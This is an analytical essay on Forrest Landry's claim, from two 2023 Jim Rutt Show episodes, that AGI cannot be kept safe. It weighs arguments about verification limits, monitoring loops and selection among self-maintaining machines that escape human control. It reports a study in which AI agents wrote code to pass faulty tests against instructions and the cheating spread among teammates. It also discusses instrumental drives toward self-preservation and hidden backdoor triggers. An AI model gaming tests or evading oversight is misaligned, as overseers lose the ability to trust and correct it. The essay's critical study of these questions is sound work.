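# Forrest Landry's argument on The Jim Rutt Show that AGI cannot be made safe

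## The two conversations and what Landry claims

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that no engineering method can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and that building it would eventually end all life on Earth, including human life. AGI means, roughly, an AI system that can take on any task a human can. Others who worry about AGI usually treat its dangers as a hard technical problem that researchers may or may not solve before it is built. Landry presented his argument to a general audience in March 2023, in two long conversations with the podcast host Jim Rutt.

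Landry writes mostly about metaphysics and about how software tools affect the way people run very large systems. He founded a company called Magic Flight, comes from three generations of woodworkers, and has worked on software systems for the FBI and the Library of Congress, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 183 Forrest Landry Part 2* (2023). Rutt, who came to podcasting from business, ran Network Solutions, which operated the .com, .net and .org domains until Verisign acquired it in 2000. He also chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Jim Rutt*. Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt* lists him as an advisory board member in memoriam, which suggests he has since died.

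Rutt and Landry first talked about AI risk on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The recording came out on 23 March as The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 181 Forrest Landry Part 1* (2023). They spoke again 17 days after the first conversation, for an episode published on 4 April. Rutt had by then written four programs that used GPT-4, and he remarks in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183* that the interval felt like a century. Landry suggested that they might need a third interview to discuss how to redesign civilisation, and Rutt was open to it, but there is no sign that it took place. Landry is not among the guests in the twenty episodes from September 2025 to May 2026 listed in Play Podcasts' *The Jim Rutt Show*, and no Part 3 has turned up from the years before. Both transcripts are rough and neither man revised them, so they are more reliable for the general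 argument than for exact wording.

### The terms

Landry sorts AI systems by how many domains they act in. Narrow AI works in one domain, while AGI works across many. A medical chatbot that answers health questions is narrow, and so is a robot that works on a single factory floor. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry was willing to call GPT-4 general in a limited sense because it could take in both images and text and relate them to each other. He also uses the term "advanced planning systems" (APS) for general AI that makes plans or strategies for people, such as a commander fighting a war. He thinks such planning needs generality because in a war everything affects everything else at once.

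Landry's circle also uses "AGI" to mean AI systems comprehensive enough to form a machine ecosystem that can sustain itself without people. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a written introduction to half of his argument, concerns systems of this kind. This sense of the term depends little on intelligence. Landry told Rutt that machines a tenth as smart as humans would be enough, as long as they could maintain and reproduce themselves.

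Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what is good for people. A search engine that seems to serve its user but favours whichever company paid for the top result is misaligned with that user.

Agency, which means acting in the world in a way that expresses an intention, was more contentious. Rutt doubted that a language model has any intention, because text passes through the network once and comes out again without anything in the network wanting anything. Landry answered that the intention can come from outside the model. For example, a phone app that steers its user towards adverts expresses its developers' intention to make money, even though the app has no such intention itself. He distinguishes agency from consciousness, which he thinks has no bearing on safety.

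Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a planning system reason to seek resources and its own survival. An autonomous fighting vehicle ordered to win a war, for example, cannot win if the enemy destroys it, and it would do better with a thousand copies of itself on the field. It therefore has reason to survive and multiply, even though nobody told it to do either. Landry worries that such a machine may not give a later order to stop as much weight as the order to win.

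Finally, in a multipolar trap, competitors each do what harms all of them because whoever holds back loses. Rutt's example was the arms race between China and its rivals. He said that even if civilian companies all agreed to slow down, the mere threat of war would push governments to develop military AI as fast as they could.

### Guaranteed misalignment

Rutt raised with Landry a view held by Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher Rutt credits with coining the term AGI. Goertzel thinks AGI is the last invention humanity will need to make, because it could then make all the others. Landry accepts that AGI could do anything that is possible, but he denies that it would do any of it for our sake.

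Rutt then offered a milder version, in which nothing guarantees that an unaligned system's actions will benefit anyone. Landry rejected this as too weak. He said the system is guaranteed to be misaligned with every human or living interest, including the interests of the people who build it. He therefore considers all the benefits people expect from AGI illusory, though they may seem real for a short while. He classes AGI as the final ecological hazard because it would end all life permanently.

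*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, states just as categorically that any attempt to build or use AGI eventually kills all carbon-based life.

Landry bases this conclusion on two claims. The first is that nobody can verify or control such a system well enough, partly because of Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about what one program can determine about another. The second is that selection would gradually shape self-maintaining machinery to suit its own physical needs, regardless of what people wanted from it. The first claim shows at most that people cannot rule out danger, because a system that nobody can check might still turn out to be harmless. Landry therefore needs the second claim to argue that harm is "guaranteed".

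Landry is less critical of narrow AI. He likes machine translation and transcription, and he would welcome doctors who know more. He also thinks narrow AI could wreck a civilisation within a few decades, but when civilisations fell in the past, people had the chance to build another. After AGI, he says, neither humans nor any other creature would have that chance.

### Three kinds of risk

In the second conversation, Rutt proposed sorting AI risk into three kinds because he thought the popular press was confusing them. The two men mostly agreed about fast takeoff, which Rutt associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that AGI will probably kill everyone. In this scenario, a machine slightly smarter than a human is assigned to design its successor, which designs the next, and so on until, by the end of the afternoon, a machine a billion times smarter than humans has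 killed us. Landry classifies this scenario as instrumental convergence. He doubts it could happen overnight and guesses it would take a decade or two.

Rutt and Landry next discussed misuse, in which people do harm with AI that falls well short of general. Rutt's examples were a police state that tracks every face in the street and advertising so persuasive that nobody can resist it. He expected these problems to arrive long before AGI. Landry calls them inequity issues because they give some people power over others. He pointed out that general AI could serve the same purposes.

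Rutt and Landry disagreed about the remaining danger. For Rutt, it is that AI speeds up a destructive competition already under way. Companies and states are caught in multipolar traps, where each is forced to answer the others' bad behaviour with more of its own, and AI makes all of them faster and more capable. Nobody has to intend any harm. Landry would put most of that under inequity. He reserves the remaining category for substrate-needs convergence, the claim that selection pushes self-maintaining machinery, whatever its goals, to produce the physical conditions its parts need. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts this with instrumental convergence, in which a system optimises from within for explicit goals. In substrate-needs convergence, the outside world selects among components for needs that no one wrote down.

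Landry compared competition between institutions and machines to a football match that destroys the pitch. The pitch stands for human culture and the living environment, and none of the players has much regard for either.

This disagreement matters because, if competition is the danger, a treaty or a better economic order could remove it by ending the race. Landry argues that competition only starts the process and speeds it up. Once machinery can maintain itself, the selection continues whether or not people are still racing. Rutt accepted that the risks reinforce one another, and he credited Landry with a point he had not seen before, that slow competition can act as a ratchet, tightening until somebody produces a fast takeoff, by accident or on purpose. He still seems to have kept his own way of sorting the risks. A year later he laid out his map of the subject in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP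 231 Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk* (2024), and the listed topics include runaway takeoff, bad uses of narrow AI and the multipolar trap, but not substrate needs.

### The odds as people gave them in 2023

Rutt wanted to know why Landry was so much gloomier than other people who had thought hard about the question. He read out estimates of the risk from AI from a post that the blogger Scott Alexander had published the day before, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). The median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the risk at 5–10%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it at 2%, the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%, and Yudkowsky at 90% or more.

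That selection leaves out the middle of Alexander's list. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave 10–20%, people working in AI alignment averaged about 30%, and Alexander's own guess was around 33%. With those estimates included, Yudkowsky looks less alone in his alarm among people in the field.

Landry's figure was at least 99.99% over the next thousand years. He gave it in a rhetorical question, without a calculation, and elsewhere in the conversation called the outcome a certainty. He said his figure differed from the others' because they consider what companies and markets will do, and how likely a single system is to escape control and pursue its own goals, but leave out substrate-needs convergence. He considers himself more pessimistic than Yudkowsky because he accepts Yudkowsky's reasons and has further ones.

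This is partly right, though Alexander did consider slow displacement. In one of his pessimistic scenarios, people delegate more and more of the economy, industry and the military to AI until humans are no longer relevant. But the trouble in that scenario starts with AIs that secretly have other goals, while Landry's version does not depend on the AIs' goals.

Different time horizons also account for much of the gap. Alexander was imagining AI as capable as human geniuses in the 2030s and AI capable of killing everyone in the 2040s, while Landry was talking about a millennium. A constant risk of about 0.9% a year compounds to 99.99% over a thousand years. Over twenty years, the same risk comes to about 17%, which is within Christiano's range. Landry does not claim that the risk is constant, so this calculation only illustrates how much a small annual risk can add up over a long period. They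 disagree about whether the danger will eventually fall. Alexander hopes it will, because researchers, with help from earlier AIs, will have solved the problem before the most dangerous machines arrive. Landry holds that the danger will continue indefinitely.

### What each man wanted done

Because Landry thinks engineering cannot help, he argues that the remedy must be social, with people choosing not to start the process. He compared the process to thermonuclear war, which one wins by not playing. In the short term he wanted his arguments to be much better known, so that experts would stop giving the public what he regards as false confidence.

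Landry's longer-term proposals go far beyond AI. He wants communities to make decisions outside market incentives, and he wants business kept separate from government, as many countries separate church and state. These proposals draw on his distinction between communities, which run on care, and institutions, which run on the hierarchy and transaction that people adopted when cities grew too large for everyone to know each other. He believes that small-group methods and a better understanding of human psychology could let people make wise decisions at large scale on the basis of care, though he admits that nobody has done it before. He would keep technology and use it to repair the damage it has done. On The Jim Rutt Show, for example, he floated the idea of raising mountains in the North African desert to bring back the rain.

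Rutt liked these ideas, which were close to those of Game B, a loose movement he belonged to that seeks a successor to the present competitive social order. But he objected that such changes would come too slowly. He guessed that at most a few hundred thousand people were working on them, and even that might be too high, while he expected GPT-5 within a year and systems beyond anyone's imagination by 2027 or 2028. Landry gave no timetable in reply. He hoped the gap between what people can do and what they should do would close, and he thought enough pain might make people rise up, unless a totalitarian state had by then made it too late.

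Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, had already proposed a more modest restriction. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act, and for developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, including Rutt's. He signed for a reason he called contrarian. He did not expect a pause to happen, but he thought that if it did, it would bind only the leading companies. The makers of open-source models, who had not yet reached GPT-4's level, could use the six months to catch up, which would make it less likely that one company ended up with most of the market.

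Rutt wanted nearly the reverse of what Landry was asking for. He hoped that cheap, widely available models would give power to ordinary people, as the personal computer once had. Landry replied that the internet had begun that way too, before Facebook and Google. More builders would presumably give the selection process he describes more places to start. Landry also could not share the letter's premise that careful preparation would let humanity enjoy a flourishing future with AI.

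The Future of Life Institute later moved somewhat closer to Landry's position. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Landry's prohibition would include no such conditions for lifting it. In October 2025, Rutt still supported neither kind of ban. He discussed a proposed treaty against the race to superintelligence with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, and tentatively thought it a mistake, according to Play Podcasts' summary of the episode.

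## Why Landry says no one can verify or control an AGI

Landry argues that no program can establish, in general, what another program would do, and that checking whether an AI is aligned is a special case of this task. In the first conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt asked him to explain Rice's theorem, which Rutt had picked out as the theme running through Landry's writing on AI. Landry gave the example of a radio telescope that picks up a message from an alien civilisation. Before anyone reads the message, a security analyst will want to know whether reading it is safe, because it could contain a computer virus, ideas that harm whoever takes them in, or a program that helps the aliens colonise Earth. A virus scanner has the same problem on a small scale, because it has to establish what another program would do.

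### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. It extends Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

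Rice showed that the same holds for almost any question about what programs do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the theorem in terms of partial computable functions, which are the possible input-output behaviours of programs, including programs that never answer on some inputs. If a set P contains at least one of these functions but not all of them, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function it computes is in P. For example, P might be the set of behaviours that include a harmful output. The theorem applies only to behaviour, not to properties of the code such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which is easy to check.

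The proof shows that anyone who had such a checker could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker C can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour is harmful. Let H be some program that is harmful.
2. Take any program M and any input w. We want to know whether M stops on w.
3. Write a new program N. Whatever input N receives, it first runs M on w and throws away the result, and then it behaves exactly like H.
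4. If M stops on w, N reaches its second stage and does what H does, so N is harmful. If M never stops, N never gets past its first stage and never outputs anything, so N is harmless.
5. C's verdict on N therefore reveals whether M stops on w. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M and w, so C cannot exist.

Step 4 assumes that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property in question. If such a program has the property, as it does when the property is "safe", the proof uses the opposite property instead. This works because an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.

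### What the theorem leaves open

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same construction for AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Their version of N runs an arbitrary program and then a routine called HarmHumans. They concluded that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every state of the world, whether running the program will harm people. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assumed that such a machine must be able to simulate any program.

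CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers need to check only the program they are about to run, not every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system does what its specification requires. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also questioned the assumption about superintelligence. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people do not pick programs at random, and developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary ones. CSER accepted that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

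Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who uses the same example of alien code, responds to this in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*. He accepts that we design our programs, but argues that most AGI projects do no safety work, so what they produce might as well be arbitrary. That is a fair criticism of the projects, but it doesn't make the theorem apply, because a network that nobody understands is still one particular program, and somebody might come to understand it.

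Some programs can't be proved safe from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if they are safe. One example would be a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and launches a missile if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from those axioms. An engineer who wants a safe system can avoid building such programs.

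Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose a systematic way to do this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They would start with a finite set of components proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This gives an infinite family of AI systems, each with a proof of alignment. They also point out that an ordinary feed-forward network, in which data passes through a fixed number of layers, always stops. If its input has L bits, one could in principle settle the question by checking all 2^L possible inputs. This is infeasible in practice, since even a 125-character prompt, at eight bits per character, has about 10^301 possible versions. They suggest another method that needs less computation, a filter that judges each output as it appears and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The filter works only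 if somebody can write a reliable test for bad outputs, which they admit is the main difficulty.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a preprint of the same work, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that a model that always stops can become part of an agent that may never stop, if a surrounding program keeps feeding the model new inputs. A filter that judges single outputs also gives no guarantee about a long series of them. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This would rule out the kind of AGI that worries Landry, which keeps running and maintaining itself indefinitely.

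Gumbau Mezquita thinks restricting AI to machines that halt does not solve the problem. He grants that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though this may be far beyond any real computer. But he argues that an AGI that rewrites itself could end up in any of infinitely many finite configurations, and that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He also proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status.

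He then draws a stronger conclusion, that even when a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next change. This does not follow, and his own example is a counterexample. There, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the change always produces a program that answers at most one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules of self-modification, but even then it only rules out a single algorithm that works for every program. Developers could still require a proof that each change is safe before letting a system make it.

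Such proofs also help with the related worry of who checks the checker. Landry told Rutt that machine oversight cannot replace human oversight because of Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita argues similarly that only another AGI could audit an AGI, and that the second would need its own auditor, and so on without end. But checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be a program small enough for people to inspect, so the regress stops wherever a proof exists.

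Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem on different grounds. He builds a separate formalism for traits such as being moral or contained, and concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has them. On his account, it is not even clear that the general problem is impossible.

Landry goes well beyond these results. When he returned to The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt summed up the theorem as meaning that we can't be 100% certain a complicated program is aligned. Landry said this was too weak. In his view, we can't assert that an AI system will be even 10% aligned over even ten minutes.

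Rice's theorem does not support this. It concerns what a program does with no time limit. In ten minutes, a computer can take only so many steps and read only so much input, so an algorithm could in principle test every input that fits within that limit. The theorem also does not involve probabilities, so it cannot rule out an estimate of 10%, or of 99.9%. Alfonseca and colleagues, who otherwise side with Landry, expect that in the best case the error rate could be made arbitrarily low, though never zero.

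Landry's reply to the idea of trying inputs is that you only find out what a program does by running it, and by then you have already taken the risk. One could run a copy in isolation if the program only produces text. His argument is stronger for a machine that acts in the world, because an isolated copy will not receive the inputs the real one would. But this argument is about the limits of testing and doesn't need a theorem.

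The theorem may still affect who bears the burden of proof. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* accepts that undecidability does not stop anyone from building reliable calculators. It argues only that AI researchers would have to show that their system will not end up running arbitrary programs. It leaves open whether a system could be that constrained and still be generally intelligent.

### The five requirements and the control loop

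Landry told Rutt that the impossibility of safe AGI is over-determined, meaning that several separate arguments lead to it, of which Rice's theorem is only one. Another is that a safety method would have to know the system's inputs, model how the system works inside, predict its outputs, judge whether those outputs are safe, and prevent the ones that aren't. Failing at any one of these would defeat the method, and Landry holds that it would fail at all five.

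His reasons are much weaker than his conclusion. In the first conversation, he said that it is not *always* possible to know the inputs *completely* or to predict the outputs, and he said the same of the other steps. This is true, but it is also true of aircraft. In the second conversation, he accepted that people can know approximately what the inputs are and what the system might do, and he set a more sensible standard. He said AGI should meet a safety threshold like the one the US Federal Aviation Administration sets for aircraft, and each of the five steps should be accurate enough to make that possible. His argument then depends on how accurate each step can be and how accurate it needs to be, but he gave no figure for either.

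Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentored and who has written several introductions to his arguments, turns the five requirements into a control loop. The loop detects what is happening in the environment, models it, simulates what will follow, compares this with a standard of human safety, and corrects the machine's actions before starting again. In Ellen's version, the AGI itself has to run this loop to stay aligned. He argues that less control is possible than necessary, because each step misses something and the losses multiply.

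Ellen gives no numbers, but if each of five steps handles 90% of the relevant effects, and the misses are independent, the loop corrects only about 59% of the effects in one pass. At 99% per step, it corrects about 95%, but even the remaining 5% could be serious if the machine affects the whole planet. However, the loop repeats, so a second pass can catch what the first missed. At 90% per step, ten independent passes would leave only about one effect in 7,500 uncorrected. So the argument depends on whether some effects escape every pass, for instance because no sensor can detect them, and whether any of those do irreversible damage before someone notices.

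Ellen also argues that some effects will always escape monitoring. Working out what one piece of an AGI's code does as it interacts with everything around it takes many other pieces of code, and each of those has side effects that still more code must monitor. Monitoring also takes time, and the code may do something harmful before the monitor has finished. The AGI can't pause everything in the meantime, because the monitor is part of the same system and would have to pause too.

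This argument shows that no machine can keep track of every physical effect of all its own parts, but it isn't clear why safety would require that. Computer memory already protects against errors without adding layer after layer of monitors. In a standard error-correcting code, seven check bits are enough to find and repair any single flipped bit among 120 bits of data or the check bits themselves. Ellen's response to such examples is that correcting errors at one level does little for the levels above it. An error is much harder to define in a neural network's learned behaviour than in a stored bit. He adds that an attacker who controls a network's training can hide a trigger for bad behaviour that even someone with full access to the network could not feasibly find. This seems right, and I think it is the better argument, though it shows that control is very difficult rather than impossible.

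### Ashby's law

When Landry went through the five requirements with Rutt, he attributed the failures to Rice's theorem, unnamed results about control and modelling, and physical limits such as quantum uncertainty. Ashby's law of requisite variety, the most natural control-theory result to bring up here, appears in Ellen's writing as one of a long list of questions for academics to look into.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the law in 1956. Suppose that D different disturbances can strike a system, and that a regulator has R different responses available. Suppose also that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of different outcomes, O, satisfies

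O ≥ D / R, or equivalently log O ≥ log D − log R.

With D disturbances and only R responses, the regulator must use the same response for at least D/R of the disturbances, and by assumption each of those leads to a different outcome. With 100 disturbances and ten responses, for example, there will be at least ten different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses.

Applied to AGI, the argument from Ashby's law is that the world contains far more variety than any machine could match, so the machine cannot hold the world to a narrow range of outcomes. This assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes, but they need not. The air in a room can be in an astronomical number of molecular states, but a thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off still keeps the room comfortable, because nearly all of those states make no difference to the temperature. People can also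 survive in a great many different outcomes. Deriving a limit on AGI safety from Ashby's law would require estimating how many disturbances matter to human survival and how many responses the machine has, which Ellen does not attempt.

### Bridges and test probes

Rutt's first objection, drawn from a few civil engineering courses he took when he was young, was that no engineer can guarantee that a bridge will never fall. Engineers don't design bridges to survive a magnitude 11 earthquake directly underneath or a 500-mile-an-hour wind, and traffic might always set off a resonance they did not foresee. But they can reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. Rutt concluded that Rice's theorem isn't particularly relevant, because AI safety is an engineering problem and engineers can't provide absolute certainty.

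Landry replied that engineers can do this only because they have models that predict how a bridge will behave under stress. He said no such models exist for AI. He compared the two cases to infinite sums. Some sums approach a definite value as you add more terms, so each step gives a better approximation, while others never settle, and adding terms gets you no closer to an answer. He thinks predicting an AGI is like the second kind, and that we have no approximation at all.

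The first half of this reply is strong. Nobody has equations for a large neural network that compare with those for steel and concrete. But the lack of a model today doesn't show that there can never be one. Landry's only reason for thinking there can't is Rice's theorem, which doesn't concern approximations. He also called such systems fundamentally chaotic. Weather is chaotic too, and forecasts for the next few days are still useful. Chaos would be a better reason to doubt predictions of an AGI's behavior centuries from now than in the next ten minutes.

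Rutt then suggested testing a system without modeling how it works inside. He said language models are simple in structure, so one could send a model a million test probes and collect statistics on the outputs. This is how people test other complicated software.

Suppose that all million probes succeed, and that each is an independent sample from the inputs the model will receive in use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a million successes in a row is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.000003. We could then say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than about three times in a million. This is far more than Landry allows, since he says we can know nothing at all. It might still not be good enough, because a model that answers a billion requests could fail 3,000 times within that bound. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about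 three billion probes without a failure. The bound also doesn't cover inputs that the testers didn't sample, and it counts only the failures they can recognise.

Landry basically agreed with Rutt's idea as long as the inputs stay the same, but he doubted that they would. People publish what GPT-4 writes, the articles end up on the web, and the next model trains on them. Google's Go-playing programs repeated this cycle much faster, training on their own games within days. Landry argued that once outputs shape later inputs, we no longer know what range of inputs to sample from, or even which features of the outputs to measure. The process may settle into a stable pattern, but we can't tell in advance whether that pattern would be catastrophic.

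This is a good objection to relying on a single round of tests. Developers can partly answer it by testing each new model on samples of current user requests. But repeated testing works best for harms that show up quickly in a model's answers, and Landry is concerned with slower ones. He told Rutt that the damage might not be visible for years or even decades, and would build up over hundreds of years as machines displaced people from the economy and then from any position to correct the machines. A million probes could not detect that damage or show that it will happen. To argue that it will, Landry turns to selection among the machines.

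## Substrate-needs convergence: how machines would come to displace life

Landry's argument from selection starts with the fact that metal corrodes and chips fail, so any machinery that lasts needs replacement parts. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry said that the replacements tend to improve, because engineers don't want to do maintenance all the time and will look for a part that corrodes less or does more. After enough rounds, the designs still in use are the ones that last longest and spread most easily. Landry calls this a fixed point. The machinery's design drifts towards lasting and growing, whatever people first built it to do.

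Ellen describes an AGI as a changing population of parts, both hardware and the code running on it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a nine-step summary of the argument, explains where the variation would come from. A cosmic ray might flip a bit, and the system itself would learn new code from its inputs, rebuild its hardware and connect old parts in new ways. Most of these changes would be neutral or harmful, but a few would happen to help a part persist or multiply, and those would become more common.

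This process does not require a machine to want anything. Rutt couldn't see why a network with no inner life would care about preserving itself, and Landry agreed that it wouldn't. Landry compared it to the first cell, which had no plan to reproduce. Rutt objected that plenty of early cells surely couldn't reproduce. Landry answered that those cells are no longer here, and Rutt recognized this as survivorship bias.

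This is the main difference from instrumental convergence, which requires a planner to work out that survival and resources would serve its goal. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), considers selection the better supported of the two ideas. He writes that Darwinian selection is known to produce selfish creatures and works in silicon as well as in carbon, while instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Boudry doesn't share Landry's conclusion, but his point supports Landry's choice of mechanism.

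### Ten thousand early AGIs

Rutt restated the argument with an example. Suppose there are 10,000 early AGIs in 2050. Most have no tendency to grow or change themselves, but a few do, and by 2100 those few dominate. Landry said this was the argument.

Rutt gave no growth rates, but suppose 10 of the 10,000 machines grow in number by 20% a year and the other 9,990 stay as they are. After 50 years the 10 have become 10 × 1.2^50, or about 91,000. A tendency that began in one machine out of a thousand is then present in 90% of them, though nobody designed this outcome.

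Suppose that inspectors find and remove a fifth of the growing machines each year. The yearly growth factor falls to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the group shrinks by 4% a year, and by 2100 only about one of them is left. At this growth rate, the group shrinks as long as inspectors remove more than a sixth of the growing machines every year.

Landry replies that checks are never complete. He told Rutt that everything fails eventually, and that when people close one gap, another appears. Each gap lets through a small improvement in persistence, and he thinks these improvements accumulate without being reversed. Ellen adds that the checks also exert selection pressure, because they remove the variants they can detect and leave the others to spread.

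Suppose one of the original 10 is harder to spot, so inspectors remove only a tenth of its line each year. That line grows by 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), while inspections gradually eliminate the other nine. It has about 47 members in 2100 and outnumbers the 9,990 static machines by about 2170.

So the argument depends on whether people, or the machines working for them, can remove every new variant faster than it grows. Landry asked Rutt whether anyone could plug all the leaks "completely, perfectly, forever", and Rutt said no, but the example requires much less than that. A leak matters only if the variant that gets through grows faster than the inspectors learn to catch it, and in the example they have more than a century to learn.

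Even if machines disguise their behaviour well, people could look for a growing population of them by its rising use of chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. The harder problem may be that nobody wants to stop the growth, because it is profitable. Landry himself said that most people will try to speed the process up because they think it benefits them.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares the problem to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that start to multiply out of control, but some resist it and kill the body. The summary leaves open whether an advanced AI would police its own parts better or worse than the immune system does. The summary's fifth step is Ellen's claim that less control is possible than is necessary, which it supports with an intuition rather than a proof. Landry supports the step with Rice's theorem, which does not establish how fast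 variants arise or how many of them an inspector will catch.

A recent experiment shows how cheating can take hold among AI systems even when their instructions forbid it. In Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), AI agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, but some broke their instructions and wrote code to pass it. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

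That first jump came from the team instructions, not from contagion. Vaid traced it to a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and when single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. From the second round on, though, every agent could see its teammates' submitted code in the record, which labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted, including successful cheats.

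A shared record of this kind lets a trait spread through a population of machines when nobody wants it to, which Landry's argument requires. The experiment doesn't show that hardware needs drive the process, because the agents had no hardware to maintain.

Selection also need not favour the traits Landry fears. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation and power. They compare AI development to domestication. Farmers have selected dogs and cattle for thousands of years, making them more docile than their wild ancestors. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they can favour obedience in the same way. Landry could accept this for the present, because his scenario is about what happens once people no longer make that decision.

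### Bans, barriers and the off switch

Rutt suggested several ways of keeping people in charge. He first asked whether the danger would be removed if people agreed to forbid self-modification and any growth that humans had not directed. Landry said that it would seem to be, at least in the short term, but that the agreement would have to cover every way today's machines influence the design of the next ones, including through all the companies that make the machinery. Rutt immediately said that nobody could eliminate that influence in a capitalist economy, and Landry replied that Rutt had just made his argument for him.

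Landry and Rutt passed a little too quickly over the difference between a machine that influences the design of its successor, as every product does when engineers learn from its faults, and a machine that designs its successor itself. Rutt conceded that people cannot prevent such influence. A ban only on machines designing their successors would be narrower and easier to enforce, though still difficult for the same reasons as any arms agreement.

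Rutt came back to his point that a feed-forward network only reacts, so it won't decide to make itself smarter. Landry answered that the feedback loop runs outside the network, through the people who respond to its output and build the next version. This seems right, but it means the early part of the process depends entirely on what people do, as Rutt kept pointing out.

Rutt's most direct suggestion was to switch off the electricity. He imagined founding a crackpot religion in 2035 that convinced everyone electrons were dangerous, which would put an end to computers. Landry agreed that this would work in the short term, but he worried that people would hand over control too slowly to notice, over perhaps two or three generations. By then the machines would manufacture themselves, and people would no longer be able to cut the power.

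The extinction of life would take longer. In the second conversation, Landry said the environment would very probably become too toxic for any cell within a thousand years. Ellen reports that Landry has also given a shorter estimate of less than 500 years. Life took 3.7 billion years to go from the first cells to a species that could cause a mass extinction, but Ellen argues that machines would go much faster because they would start with working code, could copy it without moving much matter, and could reproduce their hardware in days or months, while humans take decades to reproduce.

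With a new generation every month, 500 years would contain 6,000 generations, about as many as humans have in 150,000 years. But a chip doesn't reproduce itself. Landry himself told Rutt that making one microchip for a phone takes resources and coordination from about six continents. The whole supply chain has to reproduce, including its mines, power stations and chip plants, and that takes years to build even when the parts inside it are replaced quickly.

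### What hardware needs

On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry argued that selection for machines that persist would harm life because machines and living things need different conditions. Life runs on a small set of elements, such as carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, at about room temperature and ordinary pressure. Making machine parts takes temperatures well above 500 °C, and he says the process only gets interesting at about 1,500 °C. Once built, computers run best when they are cold and dry. He concludes that any choice that favours machines works against life.

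Chip plants already keep people away from the product, since a speck of dust or a little moisture can ruin it. But a factory can need a furnace at 1,500 °C without needing that temperature anywhere else. In a chip plant, the extreme heat is inside sealed equipment, the surrounding room is comfortable enough for technicians in protective suits, and there may be a city outside the building.

Landry's better version of the premise is that machines do not need what we need. People have a reason to protect the air and water because they die without them. According to *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, AI has no such built-in incentive. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* adds that machines would be better off without oxygen, because it causes rust, and that no living thing eats hardware. Machinery would take atoms out of the cycle of life without returning them. According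 to this summary, life could then survive only behind a barrier that the machines maintained, and a single hole in it at any time would be enough to end life.

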